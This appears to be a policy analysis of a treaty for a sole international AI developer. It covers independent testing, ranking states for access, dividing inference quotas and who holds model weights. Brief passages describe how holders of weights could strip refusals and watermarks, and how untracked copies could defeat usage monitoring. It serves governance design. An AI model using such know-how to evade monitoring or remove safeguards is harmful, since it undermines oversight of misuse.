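A developer that picks its own testers can choose friendly ones. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board, independent of the developer's research, that decides on projects case by case. For a sole developer, the board could also keep a list of qualified teams and assign them to models. The developer could object to a team on security grounds, but only in writing, and the board would decide.

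Under the EU code, an evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. This definition works for companies but leaves a gap for an international body. A member state that funds the developer doesn't depend on it financially, but has a strong reason to want a good report on a project it has paid for. At least some testers should therefore come from outside the member governments.

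Those testers need money that the developer can't cut off. METR relies mainly on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. If one developer ran all the strongest models, every tester would depend on it for that computing. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that even ordinary API fees were a barrier to statistically sound experiments. The treaty could set aside a fixed share of the developer's computing for outside tests and a fixed share of members' contributions for salaries, and let the board distribute both.

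Testers now have the least protection when they publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on secret information. The four companies in the pilot had no such veto over the public report, but they could redact or anonymise their own information, or leave silently at any point before approving its use. METR also admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

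These concessions would do more damage with a single developer. If one of four companies drops out, there is still a report on the other three, but if a sole developer dropped out, there would be no report. Anonymity would be pointless, since everyone would know which developer the testers meant. The developer should therefore have no right to leave. It could ask the board to remove technical secrets, but not conclusions, within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and the report should state how many passages the board removed and why. Testers should hold back a jailbreak that still works until the developer has fixed it, with a deadline so that the developer can't delay disclosure indefinitely.

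Testers have to keep secrets well to deserve deeper access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### Should rival states send their own testers?

Neither the Chinese nor the US government is likely to accept the word of the other's testers that a model is safe. Letting each government send its own team would make the results more believable and would probably catch more problems. If each team has an independent 50% chance of finding a given flaw, three teams would all miss it 12.5% of the time, and five would all miss it about 3% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because teams that use the same methods will miss the same flaws, but rival states may well look for different dangers.

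States' testers might also be spies, and each new team could steal secrets or learn how to use the model against another country. The developer could reduce this danger by making all the teams work in one building on the developer's machines, with the same access and the same end date. Five states testing together for 30 days would all start at once, whereas separate 30-day turns would take 150 days and give the first state a four-month head start over the last.

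Each state could ask the model its classified questions inside a secure enclave. But it would have to trust the enclave's hardware, and a government that suspects a rival of tampering with the chips won't put its weapons knowledge on them. The developer might have to use hardware that experts from several states have inspected, or accept that states will withhold some questions.

The teams may also disagree. A state could declare a model unsafe because it fears the economic effects, or safe because it wants the model quickly. The treaty could require any team that wants to stop a release to show its evidence to the others, who would try to reproduce the result. The board could appoint a small group with clearance from several states to review classified evidence, although rival states may not agree on its members.

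## Sorting states into classes of access

Government testers need a new model for a few weeks, but their governments will want ministries, hospitals, armies and companies to have it for years. The treaty has to settle whether every state gets it on the same terms. A state's class affects everyone who lives there. If the developer serves nobody in a country, a hospital there can't join the trusted tier, however good its security is.

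The evidence here comes from one detailed plan for an international developer and from two American programmes that ranked countries, one for a fighter aircraft and the other for AI chips.

### Five grounds for ranking

| Ground | Whom it rewards | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | States that supply money, chips or staff | Poor states, even those that keep every rule |
| Compliance with training limits | States that let inspectors confirm that nobody is breaking the limit | States that break it, or that keep it but refuse inspection |
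| Security | States that can protect logins, equipment and copies of a model | States with weak cyber defences, many of them poor |
| Alliance | Friends of the leading members | Rivals and non-aligned states, even those that comply |
| Need | States where access would do the most good | Rich states, which may then refuse to pay |

Sorting states by compliance fits the treaty best, because the arrangement depends on other states not training large models. It is also an easy test for most poor states, which have few large data centres to inspect. Belfield (2024) proposes, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that a state be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its system for regulating frontier AI. A country that has never trained a model could be refused certification because it lacks the officials to run such a system.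 It would be fairer to judge states on whether anyone there is breaking the limit on training.

But a state's compliance with the training limit is a poor guide to how it would use a model. A government could comply fully and still use the model to track dissidents, and good security against theft would not restrain its own police. States therefore tend to treat alliance as a sign of good intentions. If access depends on alliance, a rival gets nothing in return for keeping the limit, and rivals with many chips are the states whose compliance matters most.

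Need is the only ground for sorting states that reflects how much good access would do. Sorting by need would require a measure, perhaps income or doctors per head, and would not protect against misuse. Neither the plan nor the two American programmes ranks states by need.

### The classes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's January 2026 plan, "Intelsat for AGI", combines contribution, alliance and compliance. It is modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network in the 1960s and tied each state's investment to its use of the network. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

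The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more willing to join. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

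Other governments can become investing members by buying shares and accepting the rules. So can companies, though the draft treaty admits only those worth more than $1 trillion. Members receive profits in proportion to their investment. Member states also gain a say in decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. These states promise not to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approves and can check that the model isn't learning to automate AI research. Because the project could license large training runs by others, it would not be a strict monopoly.

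A state that doesn't join can still be in good standing. It must verifiably have stayed within the training limit, unless it had permission to exceed it, and must not have launched cyber attacks or other aggression against members. In return it gets:

- the right to buy API access to models that the project chooses to open
- the right to trade in AI products
- a share of the profits, and a fair share of newly valuable resources
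- a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty

Forethought describes the API access as cheap but restricted, so it would probably resemble the general tier. States not in good standing get none of this, and members stop all AI-related trade with them.

The condition about cyber attacks is one-sided because it covers attacks on members but not attacks by them. Many governments also break into each other's computers to spy. If the project counted all such spying as an attack, few large states outside it would qualify. If it counted only some, the members would have to agree on which.

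#### Dividing the shares

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. States in good standing would receive 10% without paying, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to non-founding governments and companies.

Half of the 10% goes to states in equal portions and half in proportion to population. Suppose 150 states with 6 billion people are in good standing. Nigeria, with about 230 million people, would receive 0.033% as its equal portion and 0.192% for its population, for a total of about 0.23% of the project. A country with one million people would receive about 0.034%, which is 35 times as much per person as Nigeria.

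Neither would qualify for the board of governors, which is open only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, a 1% share would cost $10 billion.

### Who could block a decision

Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whether to exclude a would-be member and whether a non-member is in good standing. The price and quantity of API access are not on the list, so the United States could apparently set both alone.

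Forethought gives two versions of the two-thirds rule. The draft treaty counts only shares of the vote. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, so any four could block it.

Under the draft treaty, the outcome depends on which shares carry votes. Shares owned by companies don't, and Forethought doesn't make clear whether the 10% held by states in good standing does. The table assumes that non-voting and unsold shares don't count toward the total.

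| Do states in good standing vote? | Who has bought the 23%? | Total voting points | US share of the vote | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Governments | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| No | Governments | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Yes | Companies, or nobody yet | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| No | Companies, or nobody yet | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States can block any major decision in all four cases, because the other states together never have more than 48% of the vote. If every share is voted, the states outside the founding group have 33% of the vote and cannot block the nine founders, which would take slightly more than 33.3%.

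The last two rows are more worrying. If states in good standing don't vote, the United States has two-thirds of the vote by itself whenever governments have bought 11 or fewer of the 23 points. It would start in that position, because the shares go on sale in stages. The founders' rule would then be the only check on the United States, so the rule belongs in the treaty. Forethought may instead intend to fix the American vote at 52% regardless of who buys the rest, but the treaty would have to specify this.

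Releasing a model takes a two-thirds vote, so the United States alone could block any release. When the vote is on a state's standing, whether the power to block helps or hurts that state depends on the default. If Nigeria kept its standing until two-thirds voted to remove it, four friendly founders could protect it, but if it needed a two-thirds vote to gain standing, four unfriendly founders, or the United States alone, could keep it out. Forethought doesn't specify a default. The safer choice is to grant standing automatically to any state that passes inspection and require a vote to take it away.

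### The three levels of F-35 partner

Eight countries helped the United States pay to develop the F-35, a stealth aircraft then called the Joint Strike Fighter. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition*, a 2003 report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes three levels of partner, based on how much each country contributed.

| Level | Partners | Agreed contribution | Staff in the programme office | Permitted use of technical data | Share of past research costs in the price |
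|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Britain | $2.056 billion | 10 | Any version of the aircraft | Waived |
| II | Italy, the Netherlands | $1.028 billion; $800 million | 5; 3 | Particular versions, and for the Netherlands also the older F-16 | Waived |
| III | Turkey, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway | $125–175 million each | 1 each | Work on the joint project only | Waiver possible |

Britain also helped set the aircraft's requirements and choose its manufacturer, while Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements. Israel and Singapore paid about $50 million each to take part without becoming partners. They received limited information and could ask to buy the aircraft, but had no staff in the office.

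The levels differed more in influence than in access to information. According to GAO, partner staff at every level had equal access to most of the information in the programme's unclassified database during the main development phase. The price of each level was also negotiable. The United States had wanted $2.5 billion from Britain, and when it accepted less, it lowered its targets for the other partners in proportion.

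No partner's contribution was large enough to buy the F-35's source code, which engineers use to build the aircraft's software. In 2009 a programme official, Jon Schreiber, told Reuters that none of the eight partners would get the code, according to The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009). An American facility would develop the software upgrades for them. The refusal applied even to Britain, which had reportedly reached an agreement with the United States on the issue in 2006, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) quotes Schreiber as saying "Nobody's happy with it completely," though he added that everyone understood.

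States were therefore willing to pay for a high rank even though they still depended on the supplier for changes. A sole developer could offer its leading members hosted fine-tuning on similar terms. Those members would be more dependent than an air force, which can keep flying an aircraft it owns while it negotiates the next upgrade.

#### Turkey's removal

Turkey had agreed to the largest contribution of any Level III partner in the F-35 programme and planned to buy up to 100 aircraft. Its companies made more than 900 components (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*). In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme because it had acquired the S-400, a Russian air defence system that could have helped Russia gather intelligence on the F-35. Turkey's first six jets, which had already been built and used to train pilots, are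 still in storage in the United States (Manuel, 2026, *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey’s F-35 Jet Transfer*).

Turkey's contribution had earned its rank but could not make up for failing on security. Its industrial role did not protect it either, because the Pentagon found other suppliers and had largely phased out Turkish production by 2022. The Netherlands would be in a stronger position in an AI project, because the machines it makes for producing advanced chips are much harder to replace. A poor state that only bought API access would have no such protection.

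Each class of access in an AI treaty needs a condition as clear as the one Turkey must meet to return to the F-35 programme. American law bars the transfer of any F-35 to Turkey while it has the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said Turkey had agreed to give the system up, but the State Department told Newdick that Turkey's eligibility had not changed.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

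A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which ranked nearly the whole world for access to American AI technology. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, describes three groups:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy essentially as many advanced chips as they liked.
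- Most other countries could each import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.
- Adversaries such as China remained effectively unable to buy them.

Countries in the middle group had ways to get more chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with America's. A company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times its country's basic cap, and these would not count towards that cap. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 chips, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap either. The rule ranked countries mainly by alliance but let companies make up for a low rank with good security.

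The rule largely ignored need. Each country in the middle group had the same basic cap of 50,000 chips, whether it had one million people or, like India, so many that the cap worked out at about 35 chips per million.

The rule treated model weights more strictly than chips. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the destination. Companies that hosted such weights abroad would have had to meet security standards, even in allied countries. The rule exempted models with published weights, and according to Winter-Levy no existing closed model was above the threshold. Allies could buy chips freely but could not store the most powerful weights without safeguards, and a sole developer could sensibly make the same distinction.

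#### From repeal to replacement

Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS sent a draft replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In May the congressional auditors decided that the 2025 announcement was a rule, so BIS had to submit it to Congress before it could formally take effect.

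A replacement for the Diffusion Rule came into force on 19 November 2026. It formally repealed the earlier rule, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also restored older licence requirements for certain groups of countries. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the transaction. The new system has no general caps for the middle group, but it singles out more countries as risky.

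BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply, so it offers no evidence on whether caps work, but it does show how quickly a ranking can change when one government controls it. A ministry that planned a data centre around its place in the middle group would have had to start again within months. A treaty would be harder to rewrite, which would benefit states that are happy with their class at the expense of those that aren't.

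The November rule also addresses a loophole that let Chinese companies unable to import chips use them remotely in another country's data centre. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they supply significant computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. A sole developer would have the same problem if it checked only a customer's location, because a company from a state without access could open an office in a state with access. The developer would also need to check who owns the customer.

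### Would ranks make today's powers permanent?

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected that the rule implied a two-tiered world in which a few countries dominate the rest, and said it might well backfire. Winter-Levy was more sympathetic to the rule but also warned that other countries might see it as an attempt to entrench American technology companies.

The objection is stronger against a sole developer. Countries that disliked the Diffusion Rule could hope to buy Chinese chips eventually, but the treaty would ban any rival to the developer's best models. Early advantages could also grow, because a state with better access may become richer, buy more shares and gain more votes over who gets access next. If the countries in good standing had 6 billion people, the American stake would be worth about 90 times as much per person as theirs, though the United States would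 pay for its shares and they would not. Forethought itself calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the United States handle the rest. It defends this plan as the best one that the United States might accept. If the United States built the technology alone instead, other states would have no votes.

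The original Intelsat offers some support for starting with temporary terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in 1964 and needed a further 12.5% from other members for important decisions. It had agreed to renegotiate these terms later, and from 1973 the new agreement capped its vote at 40%. Under the paper's plan for AGI, members would also start with temporary terms and agree permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

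A dominant state can evidently agree to give up votes, but satellites did not make the United States much stronger in the negotiations. A state that had spent five years in charge of the world's most capable AI might have little reason to compromise. The United States could also block any amendment to the AGI treaty. The plan doesn't specify what happens if the talks fail. If the temporary terms continued, the United States would gain by stalling. The founders could remove that incentive by writing a lower American share into the first treaty, to take effect automatically on a fixed date.

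The feasibility argument also justifies less inequality than the plan contains. It explains why the United States might insist on most of the votes, but not why a nurse in Nigeria should have a weaker model than a nurse in New Zealand. The treaty could allocate votes and profits by contribution, set prices by need, admit organisations to the trusted tier based on security, and open the general tier on equal terms in every state that keeps the training limit. Among the F-35 partners, Britain similarly had far more say than Norway, but staff from both countries could read most of the same files.

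Equal terms for the public would still let the developer refuse a repressive police ministry while serving the hospitals in the same country.

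## Dividing inference capacity among member states

Equal terms help a hospital little if the developer's computers have no spare capacity to serve it. If the developer charged whatever price balanced supply and demand, banks would outbid clinics, and the developer, as a monopoly, could raise the price by building too little capacity. States that give up their own AI programmes will want a guaranteed amount, so the treaty could promise each of them an inference quota, an amount of inference to use in a set period.

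### What 10,000 copies did in 88 hours

The amount of inference also matters for safety. Filters and vetting control what a user can get from a model, but many copies working together can do things that one copy cannot.

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running an internal model at the same time reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, then passed on the most useful ideas from each. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from its other projects to Navier–Stokes. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution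 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, and a single agent at that speed would have needed 100 years to write as much. OpenAI did not report how 1,000 agents would have done, and the model was stronger than any on sale, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the number of agents. But trying many approaches at once and moving effort to the promising ones requires many agents. The same method would probably work for finding a way into a rival's power grid.

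### A formula with three parts

States have three plausible claims to capacity: they joined, they have people to serve, and they helped pay. A formula can give each claim a weight:

Quota = T × (e ÷ N + p × share of people + c × share of contributions)

T is the total available to member states, N is the number of states, and the weights e, p and c add up to 1.

Suppose 50 states with a combined 5 billion people share 1,000 trillion tokens a month, with 20% divided equally, 50% by population and 30% by contributions. Each state would get 4 trillion tokens from the equal share, plus 100,000 tokens for each of its people. The remaining 300 trillion would be divided according to contributions.

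- A large, poor state with 20% of the people and 5% of the contributions gets 4 + 100 + 15 = 119 trillion, or 119,000 a head.
- A rich state with 1% of the people and 30% of the contributions gets 4 + 5 + 90 = 99 trillion, or 1.98 million a head.
- A small state with 0.1% of each gets 4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 4.8 trillion, or 960,000 a head.

The monthly quota would be worth about $15 per person in the poor state and $250 per person in the rich one, at the price of $125 per million output tokens that Anthropic planned to charge its Glasswing partners. Other weights give very different results. The table shows trillions of tokens a month, with tokens per person in brackets.

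| Equal / population / contribution | Large, poor state | Rich state | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 119 (119,000) | 99 (1.98 million) | 4.8 (960,000) |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 200 (200,000) | 10 (200,000) | 1 (200,000) |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 167 (167,000) | 40 (800,000) | 2.9 (580,000) |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 89 (89,000) | 157 (3.14 million) | 4.8 (960,000) |
| 35 / 0 / 65 | 39.5 (39,500) | 202 (4.04 million) | 7.65 (1.53 million) |
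| 0 / 0 / 100 | 50 (50,000) | 300 (6 million) | 1 (200,000) |

The rich state might leave if capacity were divided by population alone, which looks like the fairest rule, because it would pay 30% of the costs for 1% of the capacity. If it left and total capacity fell by 30%, the original weights would give the large state about 89 trillion tokens. That is almost exactly what the large state would get if the rich state stayed and the contribution weight rose from 30% to 50%. The large state therefore has reason to accept a contribution weight of up to about 50%, but no higher, at least if capacity rises and falls with contributions.

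The equal part would give very small states too much inference per person. A state of 50,000 people would get about 80 million tokens a head, 400 times the average, and could become a convenient base for anyone who wanted a lot of inference. The treaty could cap the equal part at, say, a million tokens per person.

#### Why quotas alone don't limit dangerous projects

The small state's monthly quota of 4.8 trillion tokens would cover the tokens written in about 37 projects the size of the Navier–Stokes effort. It would cover fewer if the quota also counted the tokens agents read, a figure OpenAI did not report. At the same speed, the state could keep 45,000 agents running all month, or 1.35 million for a single day if it used its whole quota that day.

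To rule out even one such project, a national quota would have to be below 130 billion tokens a month. That is less than 26,000 tokens per person in the small state and less than 130, about a paragraph, in the large one. Quotas can therefore divide capacity among states, but they can't stop a government from concentrating its share on one project. For safety, the treaty also needs to limit how much any one project may use.

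### How ECMWF shares its supercomputer

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body with 23 member states, has divided computing time among governments for decades. According to ECMWF (2022), the centre used 25% of its computing for operations and 50% for its own research, and allocated the remaining 25% to its member states.

ECMWF's *Guidelines on distribution of computer resources* (2025) make that 25% a minimum. ECMWF can first take up to 10% of the members' portion for special research projects. It then divides the rest among the members, 35% equally and 65% by financial contribution, the weights in the fifth row of the table. The equal part gives each of the 23 members about 1.5% of what remains, so a state that pays 1% of the contributions gets about 2.2% in total, and one that pays 20% gets about 14.5%.

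ECMWF's formula for dividing capacity has no population component. ECMWF's *Member States* explains that contributions follow a scale based on gross national income, so a government can't buy a larger share by offering more money. An AI treaty that gave weight to contributions when dividing capacity, but had no such scale, would invite rich states to outbid each other.

ECMWF's members probably have less to fight about than the members of an AI developer would. ECMWF's main product is forecast data, which it can copy at little cost and sends to all members in real time. Spare computing is an extra, and a country that wants more can buy its own machine, whereas nobody could buy a substitute for the sole developer's best model.

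### EuroHPC and LUMI

EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, participating states and private members, buys supercomputers and divides the time on each one according to who paid for it. Under its founding law, the EU's share of time on the largest machines matches its share of the cost and can't exceed 50%. The host country gets the rest, or the countries in a hosting consortium divide it by agreement.

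Half the capacity of LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, belongs to EuroHPC, and the other half belongs to the consortium countries in proportion to their funding, according to LUMI's *Resource allocation*. NAISS's *LUMI Sweden* reports that Sweden paid about 3.5% of the funding and has a corresponding share of the system. All users run their jobs on the same hardware, with no section reserved for any country, so when one country runs fewer jobs for a week, another can run more.

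Small countries can gain a lot from pooling. Norway is paying €20.4 million towards LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in a programme of more than €612 million. Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) says Norway's share will provide more computing power than the country's most powerful national supercomputer.

Dividing capacity by money paid gives nothing to a country that can't pay. EuroHPC partly makes up for this with the EU's half of the computing time, which is free for public-sector users and allocated mainly through expert review of proposals. Commercial users pay market prices and can have at most 20% of the EU's time. The board has to monitor how much of the EU's time goes to each country and type of user, and it can adjust the division. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) requires the board to correct any significant imbalance between types of user at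 the planned AI "gigafactories", which will run large AI models as well as train them. Applicants still have to write a good proposal, which favours countries with experienced research offices.

### Intelsat let use determine investment

At ECMWF and LUMI, countries that pay more get more computing time. By contrast, members of Intelsat, the satellite network, applied for capacity and paid charges for what they used, and their use then determined how much they had to invest.

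Intelsat's operating agreement set each member's investment share equal to its percentage of all members' use, measured by the charges it had incurred over six months. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March. No member could hold less than 0.05%, which was at most $250,000 under the initial capital ceiling of $500 million. The same fraction of a $1 trillion AI project would be $500 million, so copying that minimum in an AI treaty would shut out poor states.

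Under this system, capacity went to members who wanted it, and none was held in reserve for members who were not using it. The main agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), also required Intelsat's secretary general to hold regional meetings to estimate future traffic, so that the organisation could plan for it.

Intelsat based its first shares on international telephone traffic, but according to Forethought, domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted. Calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam therefore increased the American share, and with it the American vote. AI use would be much easier to inflate, because a government could leave thousands of agents running on pointless tasks. Intelsat's charges discouraged such waste, but a rich state might pay such charges to gain votes. If an AI developer ties investment to use, it should keep votes separate from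 use.

### Tokens or chip-hours

Tokens are easy for users to understand, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and languages that are rare in the training data usually need more tokens for the same text. In a language that needs three times as many tokens as English, the large state's 119,000 tokens per person would cover about as much text as 40,000 tokens in English. A new model that writes long private reasoning before each answer could also use up a quota twice as fast without being twice as useful.

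Chip-hours measure computing use more directly, but the developer's inefficiency would use up users' quotas, and a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. LUMI keeps separate accounts for graphics chips, ordinary processors and storage. ECMWF uses billing units instead, and its *Special Project application* lists 3,850 million of them for special projects in 2025. The AI developer could likewise count a token from a small model as one unit and a token from its best model as perhaps ten. It could then shrink every quota without a vote by raising the number for its best model, so an independent board would have to approve changes in advance.

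The "compute bank" that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for MAGIC would have to count chip-hours, since its users would get remote computing power rather than access to a particular model. Its operators would need to monitor how much people used and for what, because a user could save up chip-hours for an illegal training run. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach MAGIC's limit of 10^24 operations after about 700,000 hours, which is a month's work for 1,000 chips. Tokens from a hosted model are safer to distribute because they can't be turned into a training run so directly.

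### Busy hours and idle quotas

Users in a state with a monthly quota could still face delays during busy hours. To supply 1,000 trillion tokens a month, the developer's computers must produce an average of about 386 million a second. If demand in busy hours is three times the average, the developer must either buy chips that sit idle at night or make people wait. Serving many time zones would even out demand somewhat.

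ECMWF asks members to spread their use evenly over the year. When demand is very heavy, it can limit a country to twice its normal share for the month. A monthly limit is too loose for AI, because a state could still use its whole month's share in one day. An hourly limit of perhaps three times the average rate would leave room for busy mornings and would limit the small state to about 135,000 agents at once instead of 1.35 million.

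Unused capacity at ECMWF returns to the centre. LUMI reclaims time earlier, so that projects don't all rush to use their allocations in the closing months. Under LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026), a research project that has used 40% or less of its allocation after six months loses 40% of the total. A project with 100,000 hours that has used 39,000 therefore loses 40,000, while one that has used 41,000 loses nothing. This gives projects just below the threshold a reason to run jobs of little value, which a gradual cut would avoid.

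The states that leave most of their quota unused will often be those with poor networks and few trained staff. It makes sense to lend their idle tokens to others each month, but not to reduce their quota for the next year, when they may be ready to use it. Letting states save tokens indefinitely would be worse, since a government could stockpile them for one enormous project.

### Selling a quota

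If the small state sold half its quota at $10 per million tokens, it would earn $24 million a month, or nearly $5 a person. The money might help its people more than tokens they can't use. But the government might also sell tokens that its hospitals need, and the buyers would probably be the rich states whose shares the formula was meant to limit.

Existing bodies allow only limited exchanges. An Intelsat member whose investment share was due to rise could ask for a smaller one if other members agreed to take more. EU states can give spare time on their AI machines to the common pool, mainly for small companies, but this time doesn't count toward their contribution. The developer could go a little further by buying back unused tokens at a published price and pooling them for clinics and schools anywhere. States would get some money without choosing who received the capacity, though secret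 resale would remain possible.

### Emergency reserves

LUMI has a "director's share" for urgent work, such as simulations during a pandemic. European law also lets the EU demand direct access to EuroHPC machines for health or climate emergencies, crises, and cases it considers essential to its security and defence. ECMWF sets aside 20% of its special-project time for late applicants and projects that use up their allocation.

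In the worked example, a 5% reserve would hold 50 trillion tokens a month and reduce the small state's quota from 4.8 to 4.56 trillion. If that state had an epidemic, receiving a fifth of the reserve would more than triple its allocation. Everyone else would lose little capacity, particularly if the developer lends out the reserve for interruptible jobs.

Governments will be tempted to describe ordinary shortages as emergencies. Defence is the hardest case, because two members at war with each other could both claim the emergency reserve. The EU can include defence because its members are mostly allies. A wider treaty would do better to exclude military uses, let a duty officer approve other requests within hours, and end each grant after two weeks unless a board renews it.

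### Who divides a state's share at home

Each LUMI country divides its share under its own rules. In Norway, Sigma2 (2026) allocates computing time in six-month periods starting in April or October, which suits a research project better than a hospital whose demand doubles in a week. In the Czech Republic, IT4Innovations, a supercomputing centre, amended its rules because rising demand was sharply reducing what each project received. The smallest requests, which together make up 10% of the capacity requested, now skip expert review and get the average score. This saves reviewers' time but may encourage applicants to split a large request into several small ones.

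Local control lets countries set their own priorities, but it also lets a government give everything to its police or to a minister's friends. LUMI's researchers have some protection because they can apply to EuroHPC as well as to their own country. An AI treaty could offer stronger protection by giving the tokens allocated by population directly to the public. In the worked example, everyone in every member state would get 100,000 tokens a month through the general tier. The large state's government would then control 19 trillion of its 119 trillion tokens, and the rich state's government would control 94 trillion of its 99 trillion.

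Direct shares would also have problems, because many people would use none of their tokens and criminals could register false names to collect more. Pooling each country's direct shares, with a limit for each account, would waste less. Governments might object to losing control over most of their quota, but those that want to serve their people would lose little by it.

### Limits on AI research

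A state could also use its quota to look for better ways of training AI. Agents can invent new algorithms and test them on small, legal models, so states could use the developer's own system to shrink its lead.

A complete ban on AI research would be hard to apply, since code that trains a harmless model for reading X-rays looks much like code that trains a dangerous one. It would also stop outside work on safety. The developer could instead limit the size of projects and ask anyone who wants to exceed the limit to explain why. Limiting only the number of agents would not be enough, because a thousand agents could write about 106 billion tokens in a month, not far short of the Navier–Stokes total. A cap of 10 billion tokens a month for each unapproved project would spread the Navier–Stokes total over 13 months, giving the developer more time to notice what the agents were doing.

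A ministry could divide one project among 13 accounts, so staff would have to check the accounts for shared code and similar questions. Waiting for approval would also delay honest projects, since a search for new antibiotics might need as many agents as a search for new training methods. Reviewers should therefore have a deadline, perhaps two weeks, and start with projects that resemble AI research or cyber attacks.

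These limits would not apply to the developer, which might be the heaviest user. If members shared 1,000 trillion tokens a month and the developer kept three-quarters of its capacity, as ECMWF did in 2022, it would have 3,000 trillion, enough to write the output of 23,000 Navier–Stokes efforts. The treaty would need to cap how much of that could go to AI research, and require the developer to publish accounts of its use so that the cap could be checked. EuroHPC already requires the operator of each supercomputer to submit an audit report every January on who used the time.

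## Deciding who holds the model weights

Quotas, project limits and audits work only on computers that apply them. A government with its own unrestricted copy of the weights could run as many agents as its chips allowed, and nobody else would have a record of what they did. The treaty must therefore specify who may hold a copy. No international body holds a leading model's weights today, so the evidence comes from published designs, companies that release their weights, and export rules that China proposed in October 2026.

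### What the developer loses with a copy

Suppose the developer finds that an oddly phrased question gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If it hosts every copy, it can retrain its filter, search its records for anyone who used the phrasing, and withdraw the model if the fix fails. If 20 governments have their own copies, the developer can only send them a corrected version and ask them to install it. Tse and colleagues point out that people who hold a model's weights get a fix only if they choose to adopt it, so a flaw in a popular model can persist in everything they have built on it.

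Holders of the weights can also remove safeguards, including some that protect people who never use the model. A developer that hosts its model can put hidden marks in the text and pictures the model produces, so that others can recognise them as machine-made. Someone with the weights can run the model without adding these marks. Removing a very large model's refusals takes skill and a lot of computing power, but one capable team can do it and post the result for anyone to download.

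According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), checking how people use a model means monitoring every running copy of it. A single untracked copy can therefore defeat much of the monitoring. One promising approach is to keep the weights only in the data centre that trained the model and perhaps a few others.

### Restraining a developer that holds every copy

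If the developer keeps all the weights in its own data centres, thieves have the fewest places to attack, but the developer has the most power. A member of staff could copy the weights, or a director could set thousands of agents to work on a private project.

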